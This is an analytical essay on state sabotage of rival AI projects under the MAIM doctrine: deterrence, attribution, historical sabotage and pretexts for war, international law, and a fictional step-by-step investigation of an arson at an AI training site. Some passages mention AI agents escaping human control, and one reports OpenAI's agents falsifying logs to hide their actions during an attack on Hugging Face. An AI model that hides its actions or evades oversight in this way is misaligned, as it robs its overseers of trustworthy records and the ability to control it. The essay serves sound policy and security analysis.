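A state that would lose little from sabotage is hard to deter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state gains 100 by reaching superintelligence first, gains nothing by stopping, and loses 10 if its project is wrecked. Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. If the rival would also inflict some other punishment, so that the state loses 100 by failing, a 50% chance is enough to deter it. Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because the attempt merely fails, and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would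 have to rely on punishment, which is far more likely to start a war.

His conclusion is too strong for a state that would give up little by stopping. A government that only has to forbid one kind of research can keep its data centres and use them for other work, but it would lose much more if somebody destroyed them. In the example, this larger loss makes failure worse. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a threat against the riskiest methods can push a rival towards safer ones even if the rival refuses to stop. They add that a state which spends heavily on protecting its project has less to spend on the research and reveals its intentions.

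The government making the threat also has to be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer living with American superintelligence to risking nuclear retaliation, and if American leaders believe this, they will treat Chinese threats as a bluff.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is MAIM's weakest point. MAD was fairly stable because each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither had to move first. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of MAD. He and his RAND colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress with near paranoia.

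Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They now describe it as preemption rather than retaliation and call the parallel a teaching aid. They also say that the race itself creates the pressure to strike early, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that pressure. They are right that a frightened government might attack without having heard of MAIM. But this doesn't show that announcing a policy of preemption makes things calmer, and the announcement could give each side a new reason to read the other's routine hacking as preparation for an attack.

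Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare such a regime, which they call Threat of Sabotage, with three other possible futures. They rate its risk of war as high, though they expect it to slow AI development without needing much cooperation. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. It seems hard to keep security at that level for long. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and rate their preferred future, an agreed halt, best of the four, but their point about security does not depend on that preference.

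### Threat or stealth?

Secret sabotage protects the saboteur from retaliation, but a threat works only if the other side knows about it. In their proposal for MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they also favour cyberattacks that leave few signs, partly because these cause little diplomatic trouble.

Wildeford and Delaney list poor attribution as one way MAIM falls short of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", since the risk of sabotage can deter a developer regardless of where the sabotage comes from. They are right to the extent that a company has a reason not to start the kind of project it expects someone to sabotage, even if it doesn't know who would do it.

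But the company needs a reason to have that expectation. If hackers spoil a training run and the engineers blame their own design, the engineers will try again without having learned about any red line. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can signal to a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the victim recognises the attack and can work out who objected to what.

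People debating this question often conflate two aims. Deterrence by threat is meant to change the rival's decision, while prevention by stealth delays the project whatever the rival decides.

| | Deterrence by threat | Prevention by stealth |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival must know beforehand | Who will act, what would provoke them and what would satisfy them | Nothing |
| What the rival should think after an attack | That it was deliberate, and who did it | That it was bad luck |
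| Attribution needed | Enough to convince the rival's leaders, in private | None, and doubt protects the saboteur if the sabotage is discovered |
| How it fails | The rival blames an accident or a third country | The rival finds out, or recovers and carries on |

Sabotage can work as a threat with much less proof of who did it than a court would require, and the saboteur can supply that proof. An ambassador could tell the rival's leaders privately that his government had stopped the training run, and prove it with details that only the saboteur would know. His government could still deny it in public, which would make it easier for the rival not to retaliate. But those details may show the rival how the saboteur got in, so the same method may not work twice.

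A state could also announce a general policy of sabotage and then keep quiet about each act. This would be risky because large training runs often stop for ordinary reasons, and the victim would suspect the announcer of causing every odd failure, including accidents and sabotage by a third country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot compete in other ways. If China had announced the policy, Russia could act and let China take the blame.

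Even a false claim of sabotage might work. Delaney suggests that China could say it had hidden malicious code in American models even if it had not. The Americans would then hesitate to trust those models with military work until they had checked them, and they might never be sure they had checked enough.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This threat protects AI projects, whereas MAIM exposes them to sabotage, and it does depend on finding out who attacked. The objection that China would fear nuclear retaliation therefore applies mainly to attacks that the Americans could trace.

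Officials would probably want to know who was responsible before they acted. In an exercise that RAND ran on its *Infinite Potential* platform, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Attribution was one of the main things they needed before choosing an international response. In a real crisis over a rival's superintelligence project, officials would have to consider both escaped AI agents and the rival's hackers as possible sources of an attack.

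### Hidden, dispersed and quickly restored computing

Today's leading AI projects need many thousands of chips, mostly housed in large buildings that rivals can find. The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would change if projects needed far fewer chips or could hide them.

Hidden data centres would weaken the threat of sabotage most. A government that could not find its rival's data centres could not sabotage them or be sure that nothing dangerous was happening inside. It might then attack the sites it did know about, or threaten something unrelated to AI. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites as one way to keep a project fairly secret, and Mazarr lists concealment among the ways to protect American AI.

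Dispersed computing, in which one training run uses processors at many sites, would mainly make physical attacks harder. A saboteur would have to strike more places, with greater risk to bystanders and more chance of exposure. Dispersal protects less well against insiders and hackers, because the sites still have to share software and results.

RAND researchers see quick recovery from sabotage as a way to keep the peace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI resilient and improve its defenses against weapons that a rival develops with AI. The United States would then have less to fear whichever country was ahead, and rivals would gain less by attacking. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. Mazarr would also have each side formally promise not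 to attack the other's AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that an opaque and heavily protected race would cause panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, argues more specifically that if leading projects became very hard to sabotage by stealth or cyberattack, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

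Backups and secret bunkers protect a project in different ways, though both sides treat protection as one thing. Spare processors and saved copies hide nothing, so a developer could have them and still admit inspectors. Concealment makes sabotage harder but also makes the rival more afraid. A government that wants to discourage sabotage without provoking a bigger attack should start with backups that let the project recover quickly. This would not satisfy a rival convinced that the project threatened its survival, because only a much larger attack could then stop the project.

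### What the strikes of 2026 can tell us

Before the 2026 wars, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since openly attacked data centres, so this taboo is now weaker, at least in wartime.

But none of these attacks aimed to stop a project that was close to a decisive lead. Nobody told Amazon or Yandex to give up a line of research or face attack, so the strikes did not test whether such a threat works. Ukraine destroyed or disabled computing that a nuclear-armed state used for AI without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than four years. Attacking American or Chinese data centres in peacetime would be a far bigger step. Delaney similarly says that Chinese attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting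 over Taiwan.

A government that had attacked a rival's AI project to prevent a decisive lead would badly need to know how many processors survived before deciding whether to attack again. That number can be hard to establish. Outsiders are unsure how many of Yandex's processors survived, though Ukrainian intelligence may know more.

### How likely is it?

Delaney, unusually, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

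The 25% is the chance that Chinese attacks delay AI development by at least six months and that the Americans also back down, though he describes it as the chance of such a delay. By his own figures, the chance that the attacks cause that delay is 70% times 60%, or 42%. The chance that China tries some sabotage must be higher, since some attempts would fail or cause shorter delays.

These are one researcher's guesses, and he says the subject needs much more work. His ranking of the methods is more reliable than his percentages. He thinks cyberattacks are the most likely method, followed by sabotage that nobody admits to, such as paying local criminals to damage a site's power or data connections. He considers missile strikes much less likely, and nuclear strikes less likely still.

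It makes sense for a state to start with the quiet methods, because they take the least political courage. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military hackers already routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so they would not need their government to adopt a new doctrine first. A state that does sabotage a rival's AI project will most likely try to make the delay look like an accident. No such case is publicly known, but a successful one might never have become public.

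## Does sabotage lead to war, replace it or go with it?

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project may be trying to avoid a war or preparing for one. The victim often can't tell which, and a wrong guess could start a war. Sabotage has prepared the way for invasions, served as a pretext for them, replaced open attack and accompanied it.

### Volt Typhoon

Since at least mid-2021, hackers working for the Chinese state have been breaking into American water, power, transport and telephone networks and doing almost nothing there. Microsoft exposed the group, which it calls Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

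The American government was more certain by February 2024, when CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, expressed high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning. The argument is largely that spies would have copied documents, whereas these hackers took passwords, studied the network and went quiet, then came back months or years later to update the passwords they held. They had kept their access to some victims for at least five years. Some victims were small organisations that had little worth stealing but served important places. In one case the hackers had reached an industrial control system and could have moved on to a second. Such access could let an intruder disrupt the cooling of server rooms, among other things, according to CISA.

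All this is strong evidence that the hackers could do damage and fairly strong evidence that they intended to gain that ability. But nobody has publicly reported that they switched anything off, and Bamber and Shelley's summary still describes the case as an espionage campaign.

The hackers continued after they were exposed. In late 2023 American agencies disrupted a network of thousands of hacked routers that the group had been using, but by then it was already building another. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) reports that the American telecommunications company tracked the new network for three years and warned hundreds of victims. The hackers took a new route through as many as six networks and devices each time, according to McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (2026). Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets, which Lumen connects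 with operations the United States would need in an Indo-Pacific crisis. California and Texas are the most populous states, so they would probably come high on any list of victims. Hawaii is better evidence of the connection, because it has fewer than 1.5 million people and the headquarters of American forces in the region.

The public evidence that Chinese officials confirmed the purpose of the intrusions is a newspaper's account of how the American delegation understood a private conversation. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Until that meeting, China had blamed the campaign on a criminal outfit, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. That headline and SecurityWeek's *China Admitted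 to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* both overstate what was reported. SecurityWeek's own text calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) says the American delegation took them as a tacit admission.

If the Americans understood correctly, China was using the access as a threat to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Such a threat is more effective if the Americans know about the access. In their 2024 threat assessment, which CISA quotes, American intelligence agencies similarly judged that China would consider attacking American infrastructure if it thought a major conflict was imminent, to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and delay troop movements.

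So the same access could help China deter the United States from intervening, or fight it if it does. Having the access is weak evidence that war is near, since the hackers had held some of it for years in peacetime.

### An hour before the invasion

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. German operators lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

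The timing made the purpose fairly obvious, but a formal accusation took 75 days. In March a Ukrainian official said he had evidence against Russian hackers, and reporters learned that American analysts suspected the GRU. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia on 10 May. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Western powers blame Russia for Ukraine satellite hack*, the United States said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control. South China Morning Post's *West blames Russia for satellite hack ahead of Ukraine invasion* notes that Russia did not respond and routinely denies carrying out such operations.

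The delay made little difference, because by May Russia had been openly at war for more than two months and Western governments had imposed sanctions far heavier than any cyberattack would have brought. An attacker about to invade needs its sabotage to stay deniable for a few hours at most.

Accounts differ on how much the attack helped the invasion. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) describes an immediate and significant loss of communications for the Ukrainian military. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, also spoke of a huge loss in March, but in September he told Kim Zetter that the army mainly used land lines, with the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine had a reason to look resilient by then, but his later account is more specific and fits the fact that the army kept fighting.

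The attack was also nearly useless as a warning of a full-scale invasion. Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and released NotPetya in 2017, but no such invasion followed for years.

### Pretexts for war

Late on 18 September 1931, a small bomb went off beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang) in north-eastern China. It did so little damage that an express train passed over the spot soon afterwards. Officers of the Japanese army that guarded the railway had planted the bomb. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks the same night and held the city by morning. Within five months it had occupied most of Manchuria.

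China appealed to the League of Nations, which sent a commission under a British peer, Lord Lytton. The commission's report, published in October 1932, did not establish who had planted the bomb. The commission found that the damage could not have justified military action in any case, and that Japan's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, although the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. The League endorsed the report's main findings in February 1933. Japan announced that it was leaving the League, and kept Manchuria. Most of the proof against the officers behind the bombing came after 1945, from people who had taken part.

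Germany staged its pretext for invading Poland. On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with known Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. The invasion began the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war, plausible or not, and he had signed the order to attack hours before the broadcast.

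The American battleship *Maine* exploded and sank in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing about 260 men. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and American newspapers blamed Spain at once. After five weeks, a naval court of inquiry concluded that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, but it could not say who was responsible. Congress declared war on Spain on 25 April. In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. A later computer study found that a mine was still possible, so the cause remains uncertain, but nobody is known to have staged the explosion and there has never been good evidence that Spain did it.

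Doubt about an attack is most useful to a government that hasn't decided whether to go to war. Better attribution would not have stopped Hitler, who had already chosen the date of his invasion. It would probably have done little at Mukden, because the Japanese army was in the city before anyone could investigate. It might have mattered in 1898, because President McKinley was hesitating and an honest verdict of "cause unknown" would have given him an argument for waiting, though he also had other reasons for going to war over Cuba.

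People remember these three cases because war followed, so they can't be used to judge how often sabotage leads to war. Sabotage usually doesn't lead to war. The Black Tom explosion did not bring the United States into the First World War in 1916, and no country has gone to war over the Nord Stream sabotage.

### Sabotage instead of war

Analysts often describe Russia's alleged sabotage campaign in Europe as a substitute for war, because bombing an arms factory in Estonia or Poland would risk war with NATO. Russia is accused of paying strangers to set fire to such factories instead. From Ukraine's point of view, these fires are part of a war, since many of the targets supply its army.

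Calling sabotage a substitute also assumes that the state would otherwise have done something more violent. Russia might otherwise have done nothing to Estonia, in which case the fires added violence and did not replace a war. Nobody can observe what Russia would have done, but there is little sign that it was about to attack a NATO country openly and chose arson as the milder course.

The covert campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is a clearer example, because Israel was threatening to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. David Sanger reported that American officials saw Stuxnet partly as a way to persuade Israel not to. More sabotage followed over the next decade. An explosion damaged the Natanz plant in July 2020, gunmen killed the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's weapons work, in November 2020, and another explosion damaged Natanz in April 2021. Iran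 blamed Israel for all three.

Then, in June 2025, Israel and the United States openly bombed the nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran. Sabotage may have helped delay the bombing for up to fifteen years, but the 2015 nuclear agreement also restricted enrichment for several of those years. Sabotage sometimes made things worse. Two days after the April 2021 explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade.

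Much the same happened faster in Iraq. In April 1979 somebody blew up parts for an Iraqi reactor that were stored near a French port. Most historians think Israel was responsible. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor itself.

Sabotage caused delays in both countries, but the victims rebuilt. The delays prevented war only while the sabotage kept working or if diplomats reached an agreement.

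Networks that carry out covert attacks can also be used for open ones. Israel began its June 2025 campaign partly by attacking Iranian air defences with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country.

### Sabotage alongside fighting

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested whether cyberattacks affect the fighting in a war. They collected data on about 1,800 cyberattacks and 26,000 violent incidents from the conflict in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and sorted them by side and day. They then used a statistical model to check whether a rise in one kind of action led to a rise or fall in another over the following days.

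Violence by one side tended to bring violence from the other. Cyberattacks by either side made no measurable difference to the fighting, and the hackers had trouble even responding to events on the ground. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

The finding is convincing for the common attacks in the data, many of them crude, such as flooding websites with traffic. It is less informative about rare, carefully prepared attacks, because the effect of one big success can be hard to see among hundreds of minor attacks. The data also depend on public reports, so they leave out attacks that victims hid or never noticed.

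Microsoft reported in April 2022 that it had seen nearly 40 destructive cyberattacks in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some of them close in time to missile or ground attacks on the same kinds of target. Some overlap will happen by chance when an army and its hackers both attack every day, so the timing does not prove coordination. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) that the destructive hacking had added little to the effect of shells and missiles, and that spying may have been more useful to Russia. Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke argued the same year that hacking mostly concerns information while armies fight for territory, so hacking seldom replaces military force or helps it much.

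The most likely case of coordination between sabotage and military attack is from October 2022. The security company Mandiant found that the hacking group Sandworm cut off power in part of Ukraine on the day that Russia began a wave of missile strikes on the grid. The hackers may have been ready up to three weeks earlier, which suggests that they waited for the strikes. The missiles did far more damage than the hackers did.

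By 2026, both Russia and Ukraine were attacking data centres with missiles and drones. That fits Bateman's conclusion. Once a state is openly at war, it has less reason to choose a quiet method over one that is sure to destroy the building.

### When sabotage counts as an armed attack

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. So a state can use force unlawfully without giving the victim the right to use force back. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

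There is no agreement on how much damage makes sabotage an armed attack that justifies self-defence. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyberattack as an armed attack if it seriously injures or kills a number of people or does significant physical damage, but it records disagreement among its experts over whether Stuxnet qualified. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough.

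Burning a large AI data centre with people inside would probably count as an armed attack. Stopping a training run for three weeks by switching off the cooling, without hurting anyone or breaking anything, almost certainly would not, though it might on the French view if the loss were enormous.

France and some other governments say that several small attacks may add up to an armed attack. The victim then has to attribute every incident it counts to the same state, or to states acting together. If a government is 90% sure that a particular state set each of five fires, and the evidence for each is independent, it is only 59% sure that the state set all five.

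NATO's Article 5 also uses the term "armed attack". The allies agree that an armed attack on one is an attack on all, and each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. They have said since 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify, and since 2021 that a series of cyberattacks could together qualify. They decide case by case and by consensus, so one government with doubts about who was responsible can delay the decision.

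The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their decision depended on attribution. On 12 September they agreed that the article would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. They confirmed on 2 October that it had been, after American officials briefed them on classified evidence.

No ally has persuaded the others to treat the recent arson attacks in this way. The Viasat attack caused disruption in Germany, a NATO member, among other countries. The German government condemned the attack and said it had affected maintenance in the wind industry (German Federal Foreign Office, *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack*, 2022), but it did not ask for collective defence.

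Governments may also find it easier to hold back from retaliating after a cyberattack. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that did the same damage. The scenarios were hypothetical, and real deaths might change respondents' minds.

### A crisis over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A crisis there would involve the AI industry because of the island's chip plants, even if neither side was thinking about AI. The table separates what has happened from what people expect.

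| Relation to war | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Chinese hackers have long had hidden access to American utilities and communications, including on Guam | China would use the access just before or during an invasion, and it would slow American forces |
| Pretext | Big accidents have stopped power and factories in Taiwan | One side would blame such an accident on the other, or stage one |
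| Substitute | Ships with Chinese crews have cut cables to Taiwan's outlying islands | Beijing ordered it, and would cut many more cables instead of invading |
| Accompaniment | States at war attacked data centres in 2026 | China would attack chip plants in Taiwan or data centres in the United States |

The most direct evidence comes from cables. In February 2023 two Chinese ships broke both cables to the Matsu islands within a week, and about 14,000 people had poor internet for some fifty days. Taiwan did not accuse China of doing it on purpose. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of the *Hong Tai 58* to three years for intentionally damaging another cable. As in the Baltic, the conviction did not establish that a government had told him to do it.

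An accidental blackout could easily be mistaken for the start of a war. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, a maintenance mistake at a power station cut electricity to about 5.5 million households across Taiwan. If it had happened during a Chinese military exercise, with American ships nearby, officials would have had a few hours to decide whether an invasion had begun. The long history of Volt Typhoon would have made an invasion seem more plausible.

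Chip plants would be unusually hard cases for investigators, because parties other than China might also want them out of action. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own best plants if China invaded, so that there would be less to capture. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. If a plant stopped during an invasion, the possible causes would include deliberate action by China, Taiwan, the United States or the manufacturers, as well as a simple loss of electricity. China might prefer to capture the plants intact, but American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China might lose less than the United States if the plants were destroyed.

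Attacks on data centres in the United States are more speculative. The sectors CISA and Lumen list as Volt Typhoon's main targets do not include AI developers as such. An invasion might be decided in weeks. Delaying a training run would hardly affect it, but disrupting ports, railways and military communications might. A data centre running AI for American forces would be a more useful target. An AI company could still lose a training run if hackers cut off electricity to a nearby port.

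The legal position would also depend on where the damage was. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it could claim self-defence if China destroyed equipment on American soil. NATO's guarantee covers California and Texas but not Guam or Hawaii, because Article 6 of the treaty limits it to Europe, North America and certain other places in and around the North Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

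## How would an attack on an AI training site be attributed, step by step?

Suppose the United States and state A are close to fighting over a blockade, and a third country, state B, would be glad to see them weaken each other. At 2.40 one morning, a fire breaks out in the power equipment of an AI training site in the American Midwest. Nobody is injured, but the site loses power and a training run stops. By the afternoon, engineers have found settings in the cooling controls that nobody at the company remembers approving.

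The two states, the site and the events there are fictional. The agencies, laws and diplomatic channels below are real.

### The first day

After firefighters put out the fire, local police and state fire investigators take control of the scene. The site's operator has nearly all the other evidence, including camera footage, door records and control system logs. It also wants to clear the burned equipment and restart the site, so the fire investigators have to work quickly.

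The operator would have no obvious agency to call in Washington. The American Security Project points out that data centres are not among the 16 sectors the government designates as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. The operator would probably call the FBI. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that the bureau had increased its contacts with data-centre owners.

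A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of finding the culprit after a serious cyberattack and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victim. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now provides that help, but the operator may not get it at once. The head of an industry group told Bloomberg Government that CISA largely went silent during a partial government shutdown in the spring of 2026. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can send fire specialists. The intelligence agencies search what they have already collected for any mention of the site, though finding nothing would mean little.

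The odd settings may be weaker evidence of sabotage than they seem, because engineers rarely search a healthy site so thoroughly. Suppose the same search would find unapproved settings at one healthy site in three. Even if a saboteur always left such settings behind, finding them would then triple the odds of sabotage at most, raising a probability of 5% to about 14%. The engineers can learn more by checking a similar site that has not burned.

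On the first day, an official could truthfully say, "There was a fire. We don't know the cause, and we haven't ruled out sabotage." She should not call it a cyberattack. She should also avoid saying there is no evidence of foreign involvement, because people would assume somebody had looked for some.

### The first week

ATF chemists find petrol beside the power equipment, where nobody kept any, and the police find a hole in the fence. These findings show that the fire was deliberate. A neighbour's camera recorded a van leaving at 2.45.

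CISA and a private security company examine the controls. They find that someone used a maintenance contractor's account to change the settings five months earlier, before the crisis began. The contractor denies making the changes. The changes have done no harm so far, and they also appear at a site in another state that has had no fire.

The official can now say, "Somebody set this fire on purpose, and somebody changed the control settings without permission last spring. We don't know whether the same people did both."

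By this point investigators should have written down every plausible explanation and the evidence that would count for and against each one. Otherwise they may interpret each new clue as evidence against the country already in the news.

| Explanation | What would make it likelier | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The fire began in a worn part; the settings match a supplier's faulty update | Petrol and a cut fence |
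| Insider | An employee made the changes during his shift and has unexplained income or a grievance | A thief used the employee's account while he was elsewhere |
| Criminals | A ransom demand with proof of access | Weeks without any demand |
| Domestic extremists | A claim containing details the police had withheld; earlier threats | A stranger abroad paid the arsonists |
| Misbehaving AI agents | A developer's records show its agents inside the control network | Records the agents could not alter show no contact with the site |
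| State A | Orders or reports about the site in A's own network | The link to A rests on code or language that anyone could copy |
| State B posing as A | Mistakes in the imitation; B's officers knew about the fire in advance | Evidence from inside A that B could not have planted |

Investigators need to go through the list separately for the fire and the settings, because the answers may differ. More than one explanation can also be true, since a state can hire criminals or bribe an employee.

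The petrol rules out an accident as the cause of the fire, but an accident could still explain the settings. Domestic extremists remain serious suspects for the fire. Earlier in 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre, according to Bloomberg Government.

An AI agent could have changed the settings, but it would probably have had to hire someone to pour the petrol. To check whether an agent was involved, the FBI has to ask the leading developers for their records. The operator's own logs may not be enough. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

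### The first months

The FBI traces the van and arrests two men. They say that a stranger hired them online for $8,000 and that they thought the building was a warehouse. They know nothing about the cooling controls. Police in an allied country find that the stranger paid from an account opened under a false name, with a phone bought in A's capital.

Meanwhile, the National Security Agency links the servers that logged in with the contractor's stolen account to a group of hackers who work for A. An ally that can read some of the group's messages finds a five-month-old report listing the site among dozens of others. CISA warns the other sites, and three of them find the same intruder.

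The agencies now have high confidence that A broke into the controls. A was probably pre-positioning, since its hackers entered many sites and disrupted none. The agencies also think, with low confidence, that A probably ordered the fire. The place where the phone was bought points to A, but B could have sent someone there to buy it.

An official could truthfully say, "State A's hackers had access to this site's controls. We think A probably ordered the fire too, but our evidence for that is weak." In a crisis, a minister might shorten this to "A attacked our AI industry." That would be misleading, because the break-in damaged nothing and the agencies are unsure whether A ordered the fire.

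The government can respond to the intrusion and the fire separately. It can publish technical details of the intrusion and expel some of A's diplomats over it, without mentioning the ally's source. If it retaliated by force for the fire, it would be acting on low-confidence evidence. Prosecutors can already charge the two men with arson, but they have nobody to charge with ordering it.

### Later years

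A jury convicts the two men. The trial establishes that they lit the fire for money, but not who paid them.

Four years after the fire, an intelligence officer from B defects. He says that B hired the arsonists because it expected the Americans to blame A, and he hands over the messages he used to arrange it. A defector has reasons to exaggerate, but the messages contain the exact time of the payment, which the FBI never published. The official can now say that B ordered the fire.

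Her earlier statement about the break-in was right. Her view that A had probably ordered the fire was wrong, but it was a reasonable reading of the evidence, and she had said how thin that evidence was. A colleague who had flatly accused A would have helped B get what it wanted.

Real investigators often wait longer for such a witness, and many never find one.

The delay would also complicate any forecast of such attacks. Suppose a forecasting website asks whether A will attack an American AI site before a certain date. If its rules accept an official accusation, the question might be settled within months, but wrongly. If they require a court to find A responsible, the question could stay open for years.

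### What has to exist before the fire

The engineers discovered the break-in five months after it happened. If the operator had deleted its logs after 90 days, nobody could have connected the settings with the contractor's account. The company also needs to keep copies of its logs where no intruder, employee or AI agent can reach them.

*Data Center Security* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, advises operators to keep a current inventory of their hardware, software and suppliers, and to log all remote access. An inventory lets investigators compare a suspicious part with what the supplier delivered. It also shows which of the operator's other sites use the same contractor and need checking.

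One company may own the building, another may run it, and a cloud provider may rent the computers to an AI developer. Each has different records. WilmerHale recommends that their contracts specify who will preserve evidence and who must report an incident to whom. The companies should also agree in advance which investigators may see the records and where, or their lawyers could spend several days arguing about it after a fire.

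Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. A 2015 law protected them from some lawsuits when they gave the government information about cyber threats. It lapsed in September 2025, and as of June 2026 Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026, according to the American Security Project. The group also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. So an FBI agent looking for an insider may have little to start from.

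### Who has to report an attack

Most American AI companies have no general duty to tell the government about a cyberattack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to create one for companies in critical sectors, but the duty doesn't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule.

CISA published a draft of the CIRCIA cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's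 *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In force in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | Companies listed on a stock exchange | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Yes |
| Defence contract rules | Cleared defence contractors | 72 hours | Yes |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | About 316,000 organisations | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | No |

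Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says the two older duties will continue alongside CIRCIA. A listed company has to tell investors about a cyberattack, but the attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security. States also have their own data breach laws, but these mostly concern stolen personal information and would probably not apply to altered cooling controls.

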